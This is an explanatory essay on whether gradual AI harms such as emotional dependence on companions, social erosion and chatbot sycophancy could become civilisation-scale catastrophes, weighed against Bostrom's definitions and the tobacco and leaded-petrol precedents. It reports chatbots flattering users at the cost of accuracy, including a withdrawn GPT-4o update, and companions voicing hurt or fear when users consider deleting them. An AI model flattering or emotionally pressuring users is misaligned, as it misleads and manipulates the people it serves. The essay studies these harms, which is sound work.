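# Gradual social and psychological harms from AI as civilisation-scale risks

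## The harms in question and the dispute over their scale

Gradual harm from artificial intelligence (AI) builds up over years through many small effects, with no single event causing most of it. Social and psychological harms of this kind affect how people relate to one another, what they believe and how good their judgement is. Some people see them as ordinary problems, similar to ones societies already deal with, such as gambling, loneliness and poor schooling, and serious enough to justify spending and laws. Others think they could grow into a global catastrophe, meaning very great harm across the world from which recovery is possible. Some even fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. The term "civilisation-scale harm" covers both kinds of catastrophe.

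### Three families of harm

One of these harms is emotional dependence on AI companions, meaning reliance on them for comfort or connection that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms the rest of their life. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, so a general assistant qualifies if someone treats it as a friend. For example, a man might start talking to a chatbot in the evenings after a divorce. A year later, he might be turning down invitations to get home to it and sleeping badly when the service is down, and he might have tried twice to cut back.

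Social erosion is a lasting decline, across a population, in human contact, trust and the ability to act together. For example, students in a school class might start taking their quarrels and homework to a chatbot instead of to each other. Each might get better advice, but they would also owe each other fewer favours and know each other less well, even though nobody chose that outcome. Knox and colleagues use the term "reduced human social influence" for one route to social erosion, in which a falling share of the social influence on people comes from other people. The loss can occur even if every user is content, so it is hard to detect by asking users how they feel.

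The harms also include damage to belief, judgement and skill. For example, a shop owner might have a chatbot check each contract and gradually stop reading them herself. Two years later, she misses a bad clause that she would once have caught, and when she does read a contract and disagrees with the chatbot, she assumes that she is wrong. Psychologists would call this a combination of cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to a tool or another person) and automation bias (trusting an automated output too readily).

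The families overlap. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures drawn from a corpus of incidents, emotional and cognitive dependence appear as two forms of one problem, which accounts for 54 of 695 cases. In 49 of those 54 the AI system had little power to act on its own. Repeated conversation was enough. (A corpus of incidents shows what can happen, and says little about how often it does.)

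### How a chatbot comes to flatter

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a very large network of adjustable numerical connections that predicts what comes next in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an immense body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever a prediction is wrong. Post-training then shapes the model into a usable assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns from those choices to score any answer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

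That procedure does not distinguish between an answer people like because it is right and one they like because it agrees with them. This leads to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. In an idealised version of RLHF, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. Suppose a user asserts something false, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If agreeing answers earn one point more reward than correcting ones, agreement rises to about 54% with β = 1 and about 76% with β = 2. For a model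 that initially agrees only 1% of the time, because it has learned the fact well, agreement rises to just under 3% with β = 1. Training can therefore greatly amplify a bias in the reward when the model is initially uncertain, but the bias itself has to come from the people who compared the answers.

A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model. The update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and other features. OpenAI wrote afterwards that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The changes had weakened an older signal that, in the company's words, "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). OpenAI withdrew the update.

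People's taste for flattery seems weaker than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human choices. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, crowdworkers chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; the rest were ties. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the two shares were almost equal. Much of the preference also came from cases where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

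One of their results suggests the opposite, and it bears on companions. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, the more validating answer won by 23 percentage points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or a personal relationship. Annotators in the five-country collection leaned slightly against validation in the same kind of case. So it matters who judges the answers, and a person in the middle of a quarrel is probably not the best judge of advice about it.

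### Memory, availability and attachment

Many chatbots store facts about the user and feed them to the model with each new message, which can make the model less candid. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, the largest effect they found in deployed use.

Memory also makes a chatbot seem like a person. According to research collected in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people attribute human qualities to a chatbot because of its language, displays of memory and emotional responsiveness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this reaction to seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, all fluent and fitting speech came from a mind, so people infer a mind when they encounter such speech. Users did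 this even with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's crude early chatbot, and Freire and colleagues think that knowing they are talking to a computer may not stop people from doing it.

The constant availability of AI companions can also contribute to harm. Human friends sleep, get bored, move away and die. An AI companion need not do any of these things, which Knox and colleagues call the absence of natural endpoints. Users of Replika, a companion app, have described feeling guilty at the thought of deleting or neglecting their companion, and some companions have responded to the prospect with expressions of hurt or fear. Business incentives can add to the problem. The developers of XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Knox and colleagues present most of their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test. Constant availability also has benefits. The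 *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists round-the-clock access among the strengths of specialist chatbots that help people manage depression.

### How many people use these systems

OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). CTV News reported that the figure was 900 million in late February. These counts may include people who typed only one question in the week.

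American polls give a better idea of habits, although they disagree. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, polled adults in May 2026 and found that 65% had used a language model in the past week, a higher figure for what sounds like a stricter question. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain the gap, and the two polls together support only a rough estimate of between half and two-thirds. Heavy use is growing faster than use in general. The share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

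How many people use AI for company depends heavily on the definition. Some dedicated companion apps have tens of millions of active users. Count general assistants too and the numbers jump:

| Who | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who use the internet, 2026 | Significant emotional or social ties with AI | 27% |
| People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 2026 | Having used AI as a companion | 33% |
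| US teenagers, 2025 | Using AI companions at least a few times a month | 52% |

The adult figure comes from Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). The polling company Gallup surveyed the 16 countries, and Gault (2026) describes the survey in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Knox and colleagues cite the teenage figure from the non-profit Common Sense Media. The rows are not comparable because "ties", "companion" and "a few times a month" measure different things.

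None of this measures harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. If that rate held across 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million people would show such signs, which would be an enormous caseload for any health service but a tiny fraction of humanity.

The public is uneasy, at least in the United States. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 69% of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on it for answers. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who turn to them for social and mental health support than think they help. These findings measure worry, which might turn out to be a good forecast, but people have worried about most new media.

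### Social risk and existential risk

For years, researchers treated harms of this sort separately from threats to human survival. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, writes that they distinguished the two by how far a harm reaches and whether people can recover from it. They classed biased algorithms, false news and intrusive surveillance as "social" or "ethical" risks, and used "existential" risk mainly to mean a superintelligent AI that escapes human control. Kasirzadeh suggests that the split arose partly for intellectual reasons, because existential-risk research grew out of models of goal-seeking agents while research on social risks covered a wider range of systems. The split was also tribal, because leading voices on existential risk often held philosophies such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, and some researchers on the other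 side found those philosophies objectionable or irrelevant.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Soon afterwards, a CNN interviewer asked whether he wished he had done more to support earlier critics such as Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020. Hinton replied that they had "rather different concerns from mine", which "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. The transcript is in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities in every area).

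Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he held a position of power there, especially after Gebru's removal (Fortune, 2023). Other critics objected to the focus on existential risk. *AI and the falling sky* argues that headlines about existential risk draw attention away from immediate problems, including the fair sharing of AI's risks and benefits.

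The dispute was about whether social harms or existential risks deserved attention. Neither side relied on the idea that social harms might themselves become existential. Critics like Mitchell wanted action on present harms because people were already suffering them, which is a good reason even if those harms never lead to catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh disputes this division and argues that social harms could accumulate until a society can no longer withstand a shock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much more cautious. It acknowledges that damage to individual autonomy might spread through economic and political systems and cross some threshold, but it calls such possibilities "highly speculative" and adds that researchers lack methods to detect or measure these effects. Without that evidence, the size of the danger remains an open question.

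Three questions therefore need answers. The first is whether gradual harms can reach civilisation scale or will level off as people and institutions adapt. The second is how large and how permanent a harm must be to count as civilisation-scale. The third is how these harms compare with an AI takeover, which would be faster and more final, and with mass job loss, which would also be slow but would show up in wages and employment figures.

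## How large and how lasting a harm must be

Most work on catastrophic risk, including work that criticises the field, starts from definitions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Philosophers have since proposed variants, which Greaves surveys in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. For gradual social harms, destroyed potential matters more than extinction, because few people expect loneliness or flattery to cause extinction.

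### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability, and uses the first two as the axes of a grid.

Scope is the size of the population at risk. A harm can be personal (one person), local (a region or a distinct group), global (all or much of the human population), trans-generational (many generations) or pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Severity is how badly the harm affects that population. Bostrom calls a harm imperceptible if people barely notice it, endurable if it does significant damage without completely ruining their quality of life, and crushing if it kills them or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. A risk is existential if the harm would be both pan-generational and crushing.

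Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, filled an earlier version of the grid with examples and used "terminal" where Bostrom later used "crushing".

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming by 0.001°C | The Spanish flu | Ageing? |

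The question mark after "ageing" is in the original. Everyone ages and dies, but humanity carries on. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) suspects that Bostrom added the rows for generations to solve this puzzle, and thinks it was a bad fix because the scope axis now mixes how many people a harm reaches with how long it lasts. For example, a family can pass on a survivable genetic mutation indefinitely, but the grid has no cell for a harm that is both personal and endless.

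Torres would measure how many people a harm affects separately from how long it lasts. That suits gradual harms, which might affect everyone for a decade or a minority permanently. One of Torres's examples is a significant, lasting, worldwide decline in human cognitive capacities from genetic causes. Everyone would survive such a decline, and Torres would call it existential only if it drastically limited what humanity could become.

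Bostrom's emphasis on permanence draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and survivors could use that time. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time, for a billion years, and each life lasts about a century, the future holds 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

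On that arithmetic, almost any permanent loss outweighs almost any temporary one, provided that value simply adds up across lives and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person would have existed anyway. Bostrom and Cirkovic accept that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser one depends heavily on how much weight possible future people get. Someone who gives them little weight will see no great difference between a permanent harm and a very long one.

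### Where widespread loneliness would fall

If AI companions displaced so much human contact over thirty years that half the world's adults had no close human friend, the harm would be global in scope. Its severity seems endurable, because most of these people would still work, bring up children and enjoy a good deal of their lives.

In *Existential Risks*, an earlier paper, Bostrom calls a harm "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways to cope with it. A worldwide "dark ages" might qualify if it came to an end, and so would a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. Bostrom adds that such a Reich could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. Similarly, loneliness that ends in suicide is crushing for that person, but a society could suffer thousands of such deaths while the harm to humanity as a whole stayed endurable.

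Loneliness would have to be far deeper than the word usually suggests to count as crushing across a population. Bostrom's examples of terminal harm to one person include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. So the typical person, not just the worst-off, would have to lose about as much as someone imprisoned for life, and be unable to recover even when offered company. Some isolated people may already live like that, but it's hard to picture most of a population doing so unless people had lost the ability or the wish to form friendships.

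People with an AI companion might feel content. Whether their quality of life has fallen drastically would then depend on whether a good life is one that feels good or one that includes real ties to other people, which no survey can settle.

A crushing harm is existential only if it is also pan-generational, meaning that it affects nearly all future generations. Loneliness may also fail to meet this condition, because children are born without any habit of talking to chatbots. If each generation regained a fifth of the human contact that the previous one lacked, only about 11% of the original loss would remain after ten generations, or roughly 250 years (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). That much unnecessary loneliness would be dreadful, but 250 years is very short on Bostrom's timescale. The loss would be pan-generational only if the rate of recovery were practically zero.

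That could happen in a couple of ways. The cause might persist, so that every new generation finds machines easier company than neighbours and makes the same choice. Or people might learn friendship mostly from parents and peers who practise it, so that once enough of them stop, nobody is left to teach it. Both are claims about how societies work, and anyone who calls loneliness an existential threat in its own right needs at least one of them to be true. (Kasirzadeh's route, in which social harms leave a society unable to withstand a shock, would need neither.)

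### Four classes of existential catastrophe

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He defines all four in relation to "technological maturity", a state in which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

Human extinction means that humanity dies out before it reaches that state. Gradual social harms have no obvious way to cause this directly. The closest might be that people stop having children, but in *Existential Risks* Bostrom left "gradual loss of human fertility" off the list of likely extinction threats because it seemed too improbable.

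Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, repeatedly collapse and rebuild, or level off not far above where it is today. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after an all-out thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail. The explanations Bostrom suggests, none of which is a social or psychological harm, are the loss of some critical resource, an irreversible decline of the human gene pool, and a discovery that lets tiny groups bring civilisation down.

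A plateau is easier to connect with AI. Bostrom's example is a stable world regime that blocks further change, perhaps with the help of surveillance and mind-altering drugs. Progress might also level off without such a regime if people lost their curiosity and judgement. But AI systems that do research could keep advancing technology even as human skill declined.

Flawed realisation fits social harms best. In this scenario humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Bostrom means that it achieves only a small part of the possible value and has no feasible way to put things right later. In one version, the civilisation never puts its technology to good use. Machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving nobody to enjoy the world's wealth. Or there might be vast numbers of very happy minds, but with some other crucial ingredient missing.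 Someone who thinks human relationships are such an ingredient could count a world of artificial friendship as an example. In another version, the mature civilisation starts well but is bound to decay, for instance because it splinters into factions that nobody can reunite. Severe social erosion might cause this kind of decay.

In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in good condition, but something later ruins its prospects. Bostrom thinks the main danger would be hostile outsiders, such as extraterrestrials, and that people today can do little about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition. This category has almost no bearing on AI companions.

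Another part of the same paper offers a better argument for taking slow harms seriously. Bostrom wants humanity to keep its options open because people may be badly mistaken about which futures are best. That requires sounder judgement, a greater ability to solve global coordination problems, more technology and resources, and values that do not become corrupted. Flattering chatbots could damage judgement, social erosion could damage coordination, and years of dependence on a commercial product could change what people value. Because these harms would leave technology and resources intact, they could weaken humanity's ability to direct its future while its power kept growing. The loss would still have to be permanent to count as existential, and Bostrom's list gives no reason to think it would be.

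### What a count of deaths leaves out

The threshold for a global catastrophe is lower, and researchers disagree about where to set it. Bostrom and Cirkovic define a global catastrophic risk loosely, as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They count ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as a global catastrophe, but not ten thousand deaths or $10 billion of damage. They don't say where between these figures the threshold lies, and see no need yet for a precise one.

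Some definitions of a global catastrophe set a minimum death toll. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review prepared for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, traces the main proposals. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation suggested the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed at least 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They chose the higher figure to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those humanity has already experienced.

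The choice makes an enormous difference. Covid-19 killed between 7 million and 20 million people, so on the higher estimates it clears Bostrom and Cirkovic's bar easily, but it falls far short of 10%. Even the Spanish flu of 1918, at its highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani call both the 10 million and the 10% figures arbitrary, though widely used. (Laws contain thresholds of their own.)

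A death count also can't measure harms other than death. Bostrom and Cirkovic's money threshold helps a little because it covers lost work and medical costs, but a harm can also show up as an economic gain. If a man stops spending time with his friends, which was free, and pays for a companion app instead, economic output rises.

Health economists sometimes compare deaths with non-fatal harms by counting years of life, adjusted for quality. If each death takes away 40 years, the threshold of ten million deaths equals 400 million lost years. Making life one-tenth of 1% worse for 8 billion people over 50 years produces the same loss (8 billion × 0.001 × 50 = 400 million). To match the threshold of 10% of humanity dying, life would have to be 8% worse for everyone over the same period. AI might well change the average quality of life by one-tenth of 1%, for better or worse, but traffic noise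 might also have an effect of that size.

Most people would refuse to treat a barely noticeable nuisance as equal to ten million deaths, however many people experienced it. Bostrom's grid avoids this problem by rating scope and severity separately, so an imperceptible harm stays imperceptible even if it reaches everyone. However, someone then has to judge severity directly. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's version of the grid, a harm counts as a global catastrophic risk if its scope is global and its severity is "endurable" or worse. Worldwide loneliness that seriously damaged people's lives would therefore qualify even if it killed no one.

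Some definitions exclude slow harms in another way, by requiring a disaster to be sudden. A widely accepted definition for biological risks includes the phrase "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". Sundaram and Mani think it is biased towards suddenness, and they mention work at their centre in Cambridge on whether chronic diseases that spread from person to person could count. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed a definition that doesn't depend on the number of deaths. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. This definition suits social harms much better, but it is harder to measure whether an event meets it.

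### Tobacco and leaded petrol

Two gradual harms from the last century are useful tests, because researchers have estimated their totals and can follow what happened afterwards.

Tobacco killed 100 million people in the 20th century and could kill a billion in the 21st unless governments act, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) report from 2008 described in CTV News' *Tobacco could kill 1 billion in 21st century*. An advocacy group's fact sheet, Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco's Toll On Global Health* (2026), puts current deaths at more than 7 million a year and the economic damage at $1.85 trillion a year. At that rate smoking passes Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million deaths about every 17 months. (Seven million a year for a century makes 700 million, so the forecast of a billion assumes that annual deaths will rise.)

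Whether tobacco passes the 10% threshold depends on the period and population used. A billion tobacco deaths would equal about 12% of the people alive today, but only about 5% of everyone who lives at some point in this century. In any single year, tobacco kills less than one person in a thousand. A percentage therefore means little for a slow harm unless both the period and the population are specified.

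Tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century, which is a catastrophe by any ordinary standard but nowhere near an existential one. World population roughly quadrupled over the same century, and no state fell because of smoking. People can also stop, or never start. The number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, according to the *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025) from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Tobacco control has worked slowly, against an industry with a strong incentive to resist it, and one adult in five still uses tobacco.

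Leaded petrol is closer to the subject because it damaged minds. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the total IQ loss in the United States. They used blood tests from 11,616 young children in national health surveys between 1976 and 2016. No representative tests existed for earlier years, so they inferred children's exposure from 1940 to 1975 from the amount of leaded petrol Americans burned, which had closely tracked blood lead in the years with data on both. They then multiplied published estimates of the IQ loss at each level of blood lead by the number of people at that level and added up the results.

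Americans alive in 2015 had lost an estimated 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 for each of 318 million people. More than 170 million of them, over half the population, had had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood, the 2015 threshold for medical follow-up. Those born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. These figures come from a model rather than from IQ tests before and after exposure, so their accuracy depends on the model. They also include lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol. Duke University's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) describes a follow-up study by the same researchers, which estimated that Generation X, born between 1965 and 1980, also suffered the greatest losses in mental health.

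For the people affected, the damage seems to last. Aaron Reuben contrasted it with a torn shoulder muscle that heals, calling it "an insult carried in the body" in Duke University's *Lead Exposure in Last Century Shrank IQ Scores of Half of Americans*. But later generations have had less exposure. Practically every child born between 1966 and 1975 had blood lead above the 5-microgram level, compared with 1.4% of those born between 2011 and 2015. McFarland and colleagues project that the population's total loss will shrink to 709 million IQ points by 2030, as older people die and children with much less lead in their blood take their place. They also cite a United Nations estimate that 800 million children worldwide, mostly in countries that regulate lead poorly, still have high exposure.

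A harm can be permanent for a person but temporary for a population, and the total damage is not enough to tell which kind it is. Neither 824 million lost IQ points nor 100 million deaths closed off humanity's future, because new people kept being born and others removed much of the cause. Similarly, the number of cases alone would not make emotional dependence an existential harm, even if there were a hundred million.

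These examples are only partly reassuring. American officials began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, when the worst-affected people were small children or not yet born. The adults who fixed the problem mostly belonged to generations with less exposure, so we can't tell from this episode whether a badly damaged generation can repair itself. Laboratories can also detect lead in a child's blood without relying on the child's own view of the harm. Researchers have no comparable test for weakened judgement or lost independence, and people who trust a chatbot too much, or love it, may not want anyone to interfere. Both examples are also harms that people noticed and partly controlled, so they probably make slow harms in general look more curable than they are.

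### Who decides what a good future is

Bostrom's definition depends on what counts as "desirable". Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small, unrepresentative group has been deciding this for everyone. They find three beliefs behind the standard definitions: transhumanism, the view that moving beyond present human nature is valuable; total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, whoever has it; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate many choices. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism.

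Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's scheme this counts as permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, even though many people would call it a triumph.

More recent definitions avoid mentioning technological maturity. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, writes of the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential". Cremer and Kemp think this wording hides the values instead of removing them. They ask how severe the destruction must be, and how likely it must be to last, before it counts. They also doubt that anyone can distinguish existential catastrophes from global ones, because nobody knows whether a single global catastrophe can change humanity's long-term course. They would instead ask how much a process adds to the overall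 likelihood of extinction, and leave the question of which societies are good to a separate field, with a large role for public deliberation.

Bostrom had answered part of this in advance. In the 2013 paper, he acknowledges that the concept is partly evaluative. He defines extinction and stagnation in descriptive terms, and flawed realisation and subsequent ruination in terms of value. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. This softens the billion-year example, though it does seem odd to call something a catastrophe while leaving open whether it is bad. Some judgements of value are also uncontroversial. Hardly anyone would defend a future in which a few people scrape a miserable living from a ruined ecosystem while powerful technology lies unused.

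Concern for humanity's future does not require utilitarianism either. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases it on loyalty to a shared human project of science, art, justice and raising children. Bostrom also appeals to a duty to hand on what earlier generations built. *Remarks about longtermism*, a response to similar criticism from Torres, accuses Torres of treating one brand of technological utopianism as if it were longtermism itself.

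Cremer and Kemp agree that there are some futures almost nobody wants, and suggest that researchers start with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. But they deny that the wide agreement about extinction extends to the rest of the longtermist outlook.

The reply works for extinction and for the miserable remnant in the ruined ecosystem, but much less well for gradual social and psychological harms. Imagine a rich, peaceful world in which most people's closest friend is an AI system and most people say they are happy. A utilitarian who measures well-being by how life feels may see nothing wrong with it. Someone who shares Adams's view might ask whether these people are still carrying on the human project. Bostrom's definition can't settle the question, because the two disagree about what "desirable" means.

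Anyone who calls a gradual harm existential predicts that the change will happen and last, and judges that it would lose us most of the value the future could have had. Studies of loneliness or skill can support the prediction, but the judgement needs a moral argument. To count as a global catastrophe, a harm must be worldwide and seriously damage people's lives, which can be shown without a theory of the far future. Cremer and Kemp could accept that standard as readily as Bostrom.

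## Whether a slow process can be a catastrophe

Most definitions of catastrophe refer to an event, and people usually picture one with a date, such as an earthquake or the start of a war. Gradual harm has no such date, but it might still be large and permanent enough to count as a catastrophe, so it matters whether the definition requires an event.

### A decisive moment or a long whimper

Toby Ord seems to think a catastrophe has to be a single event. In a piece for the United Nations' 2020 *Human Development Report*, which Kasirzadeh quotes, he uses the word in its usual sense of "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total, so an existential catastrophe would be "the decisive moment of human history". On this view, many small losses could add up to something as bad as extinction without an existential catastrophe occurring, unless one of them settled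 the outcome.

Ord's book *The Precipice* leaves more room for slow harms. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis collects the relevant passages. In one, Ord worries that what people do about the climate now might almost guarantee a disaster in a later century, and says the catastrophe would happen when that disaster became unavoidable, rather than when the damage occurred. In another, Ord counts as a catastrophe anything that permanently keeps civilisation at its present level, if civilisation could have achieved far more. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may ruin the rest of the child's life.

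Ord's decisive moment is the point at which the outcome becomes settled, and it need not look like a disaster. The idea works well where there is a threshold, as there may be with the climate, but less well for a society whose chance of recovery falls from 90% to 80% to 70% over several generations, because no single step settles the outcome.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) already counted some slow processes as existential catastrophes. It sorts these catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. Crunches roughly match permanent stagnation in Bostrom's later scheme, and shrieks roughly match flawed realisation. In a whimper, a "posthuman" civilisation, one with far greater abilities than today's, changes "gradually but irrevocably" until the things we value disappear or survive only to a tiny degree.

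Bostrom's main example of a whimper is evolutionary. If rival groups or machines race to settle space, those that spend everything on further expansion will outnumber those that keep something back for other purposes. Humanity's potential, and even its core values, could gradually be lost without anyone wanting that. Bostrom thinks this might take a very long time but still matters now, because near-term choices may determine whether the process begins. Once begun, it could be difficult or impossible to stop.

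Strictly speaking, harms from AI companions and flattering chatbots aren't whimpers, because a whimper begins only after a posthuman civilisation exists. The paper does consider one slow decline, in which intelligence falls over many generations because more gifted people have fewer children, but Bostrom was sceptical of it. He noted that IQ scores had been rising, and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would probably make the issue irrelevant first. A similar objection applies to gradual harm from AI. The chatbots of sixty years from now may have little in common with today's, so today's problems may not continue unchanged for that long.

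### From lost value to lost expected value

Greaves surveys definitions of existential catastrophe based on how much value is lost, and most of them set no limit on how long the loss takes. Under the simplest definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

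One drawback of this definition is that nobody could be sure at the time whether a catastrophe had happened. A worldwide dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after five years, and then it would not have been a catastrophe. The definition also covers some very odd cases. Helping someone across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it changed which people were later born and so led to a permanent dictatorship a century later.

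Greaves rejects counting only the damage contained in the event itself, because this would exclude even the standard examples of catastrophes. The approach suits the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, which people call a catastrophe partly because they think of the deaths as part of the tsunami. But if a tyrant took over the world tomorrow, most of the loss would come in the centuries that followed. So nobody can dismiss gradual harms merely by pointing out that little damage occurs in any one year.

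Greaves then turns to expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people stay free and nothing if a dictatorship rules for good. If a regime takes over and leaves a 1% chance of escape, the expected value drops to 1. Greaves uses a similar case, "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", to argue against measuring humanity's potential by the best future still possible. It seems right to count the takeover as a loss of almost everything, as it is in expected value, but the best possible future is unchanged because people could still regain their freedom.

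A slow harm therefore doesn't have to be literally impossible to reverse. It is enough that recovery has become very unlikely.

If a dictatorship takes over and the last hope of escape disappears years later, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two existential catastrophes. The takeover destroys most of the expected value, and the loss of hope destroys most of what was left. If catastrophes can follow one another in this way, each measured against what remained, then history need not have a single decisive moment at which humanity failed. Ord co-wrote this account five years before the piece for the United Nations, and the two are hard to reconcile.

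### Losses that nobody notices

An expected value depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it, and Greaves tests the options with a case called "secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Humanity might spend the rest of its existence with a hope that is rational on the evidence but has no chance of being fulfilled.

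Now suppose that people find out. Their estimate of the future's expected value collapses that day. Under a definition based simply on how new information changes people's estimates, the discovery would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it better to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, and that the discovery is only evidence of it.

There are a couple of ways to get that answer. Greaves prefers to keep the probabilities that the available evidence supports, but to count only the changes that an event would cause, a method philosophers call "counterfactual imaging". The takeover changes how firmly the regime holds power but the discovery doesn't, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe. Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent.

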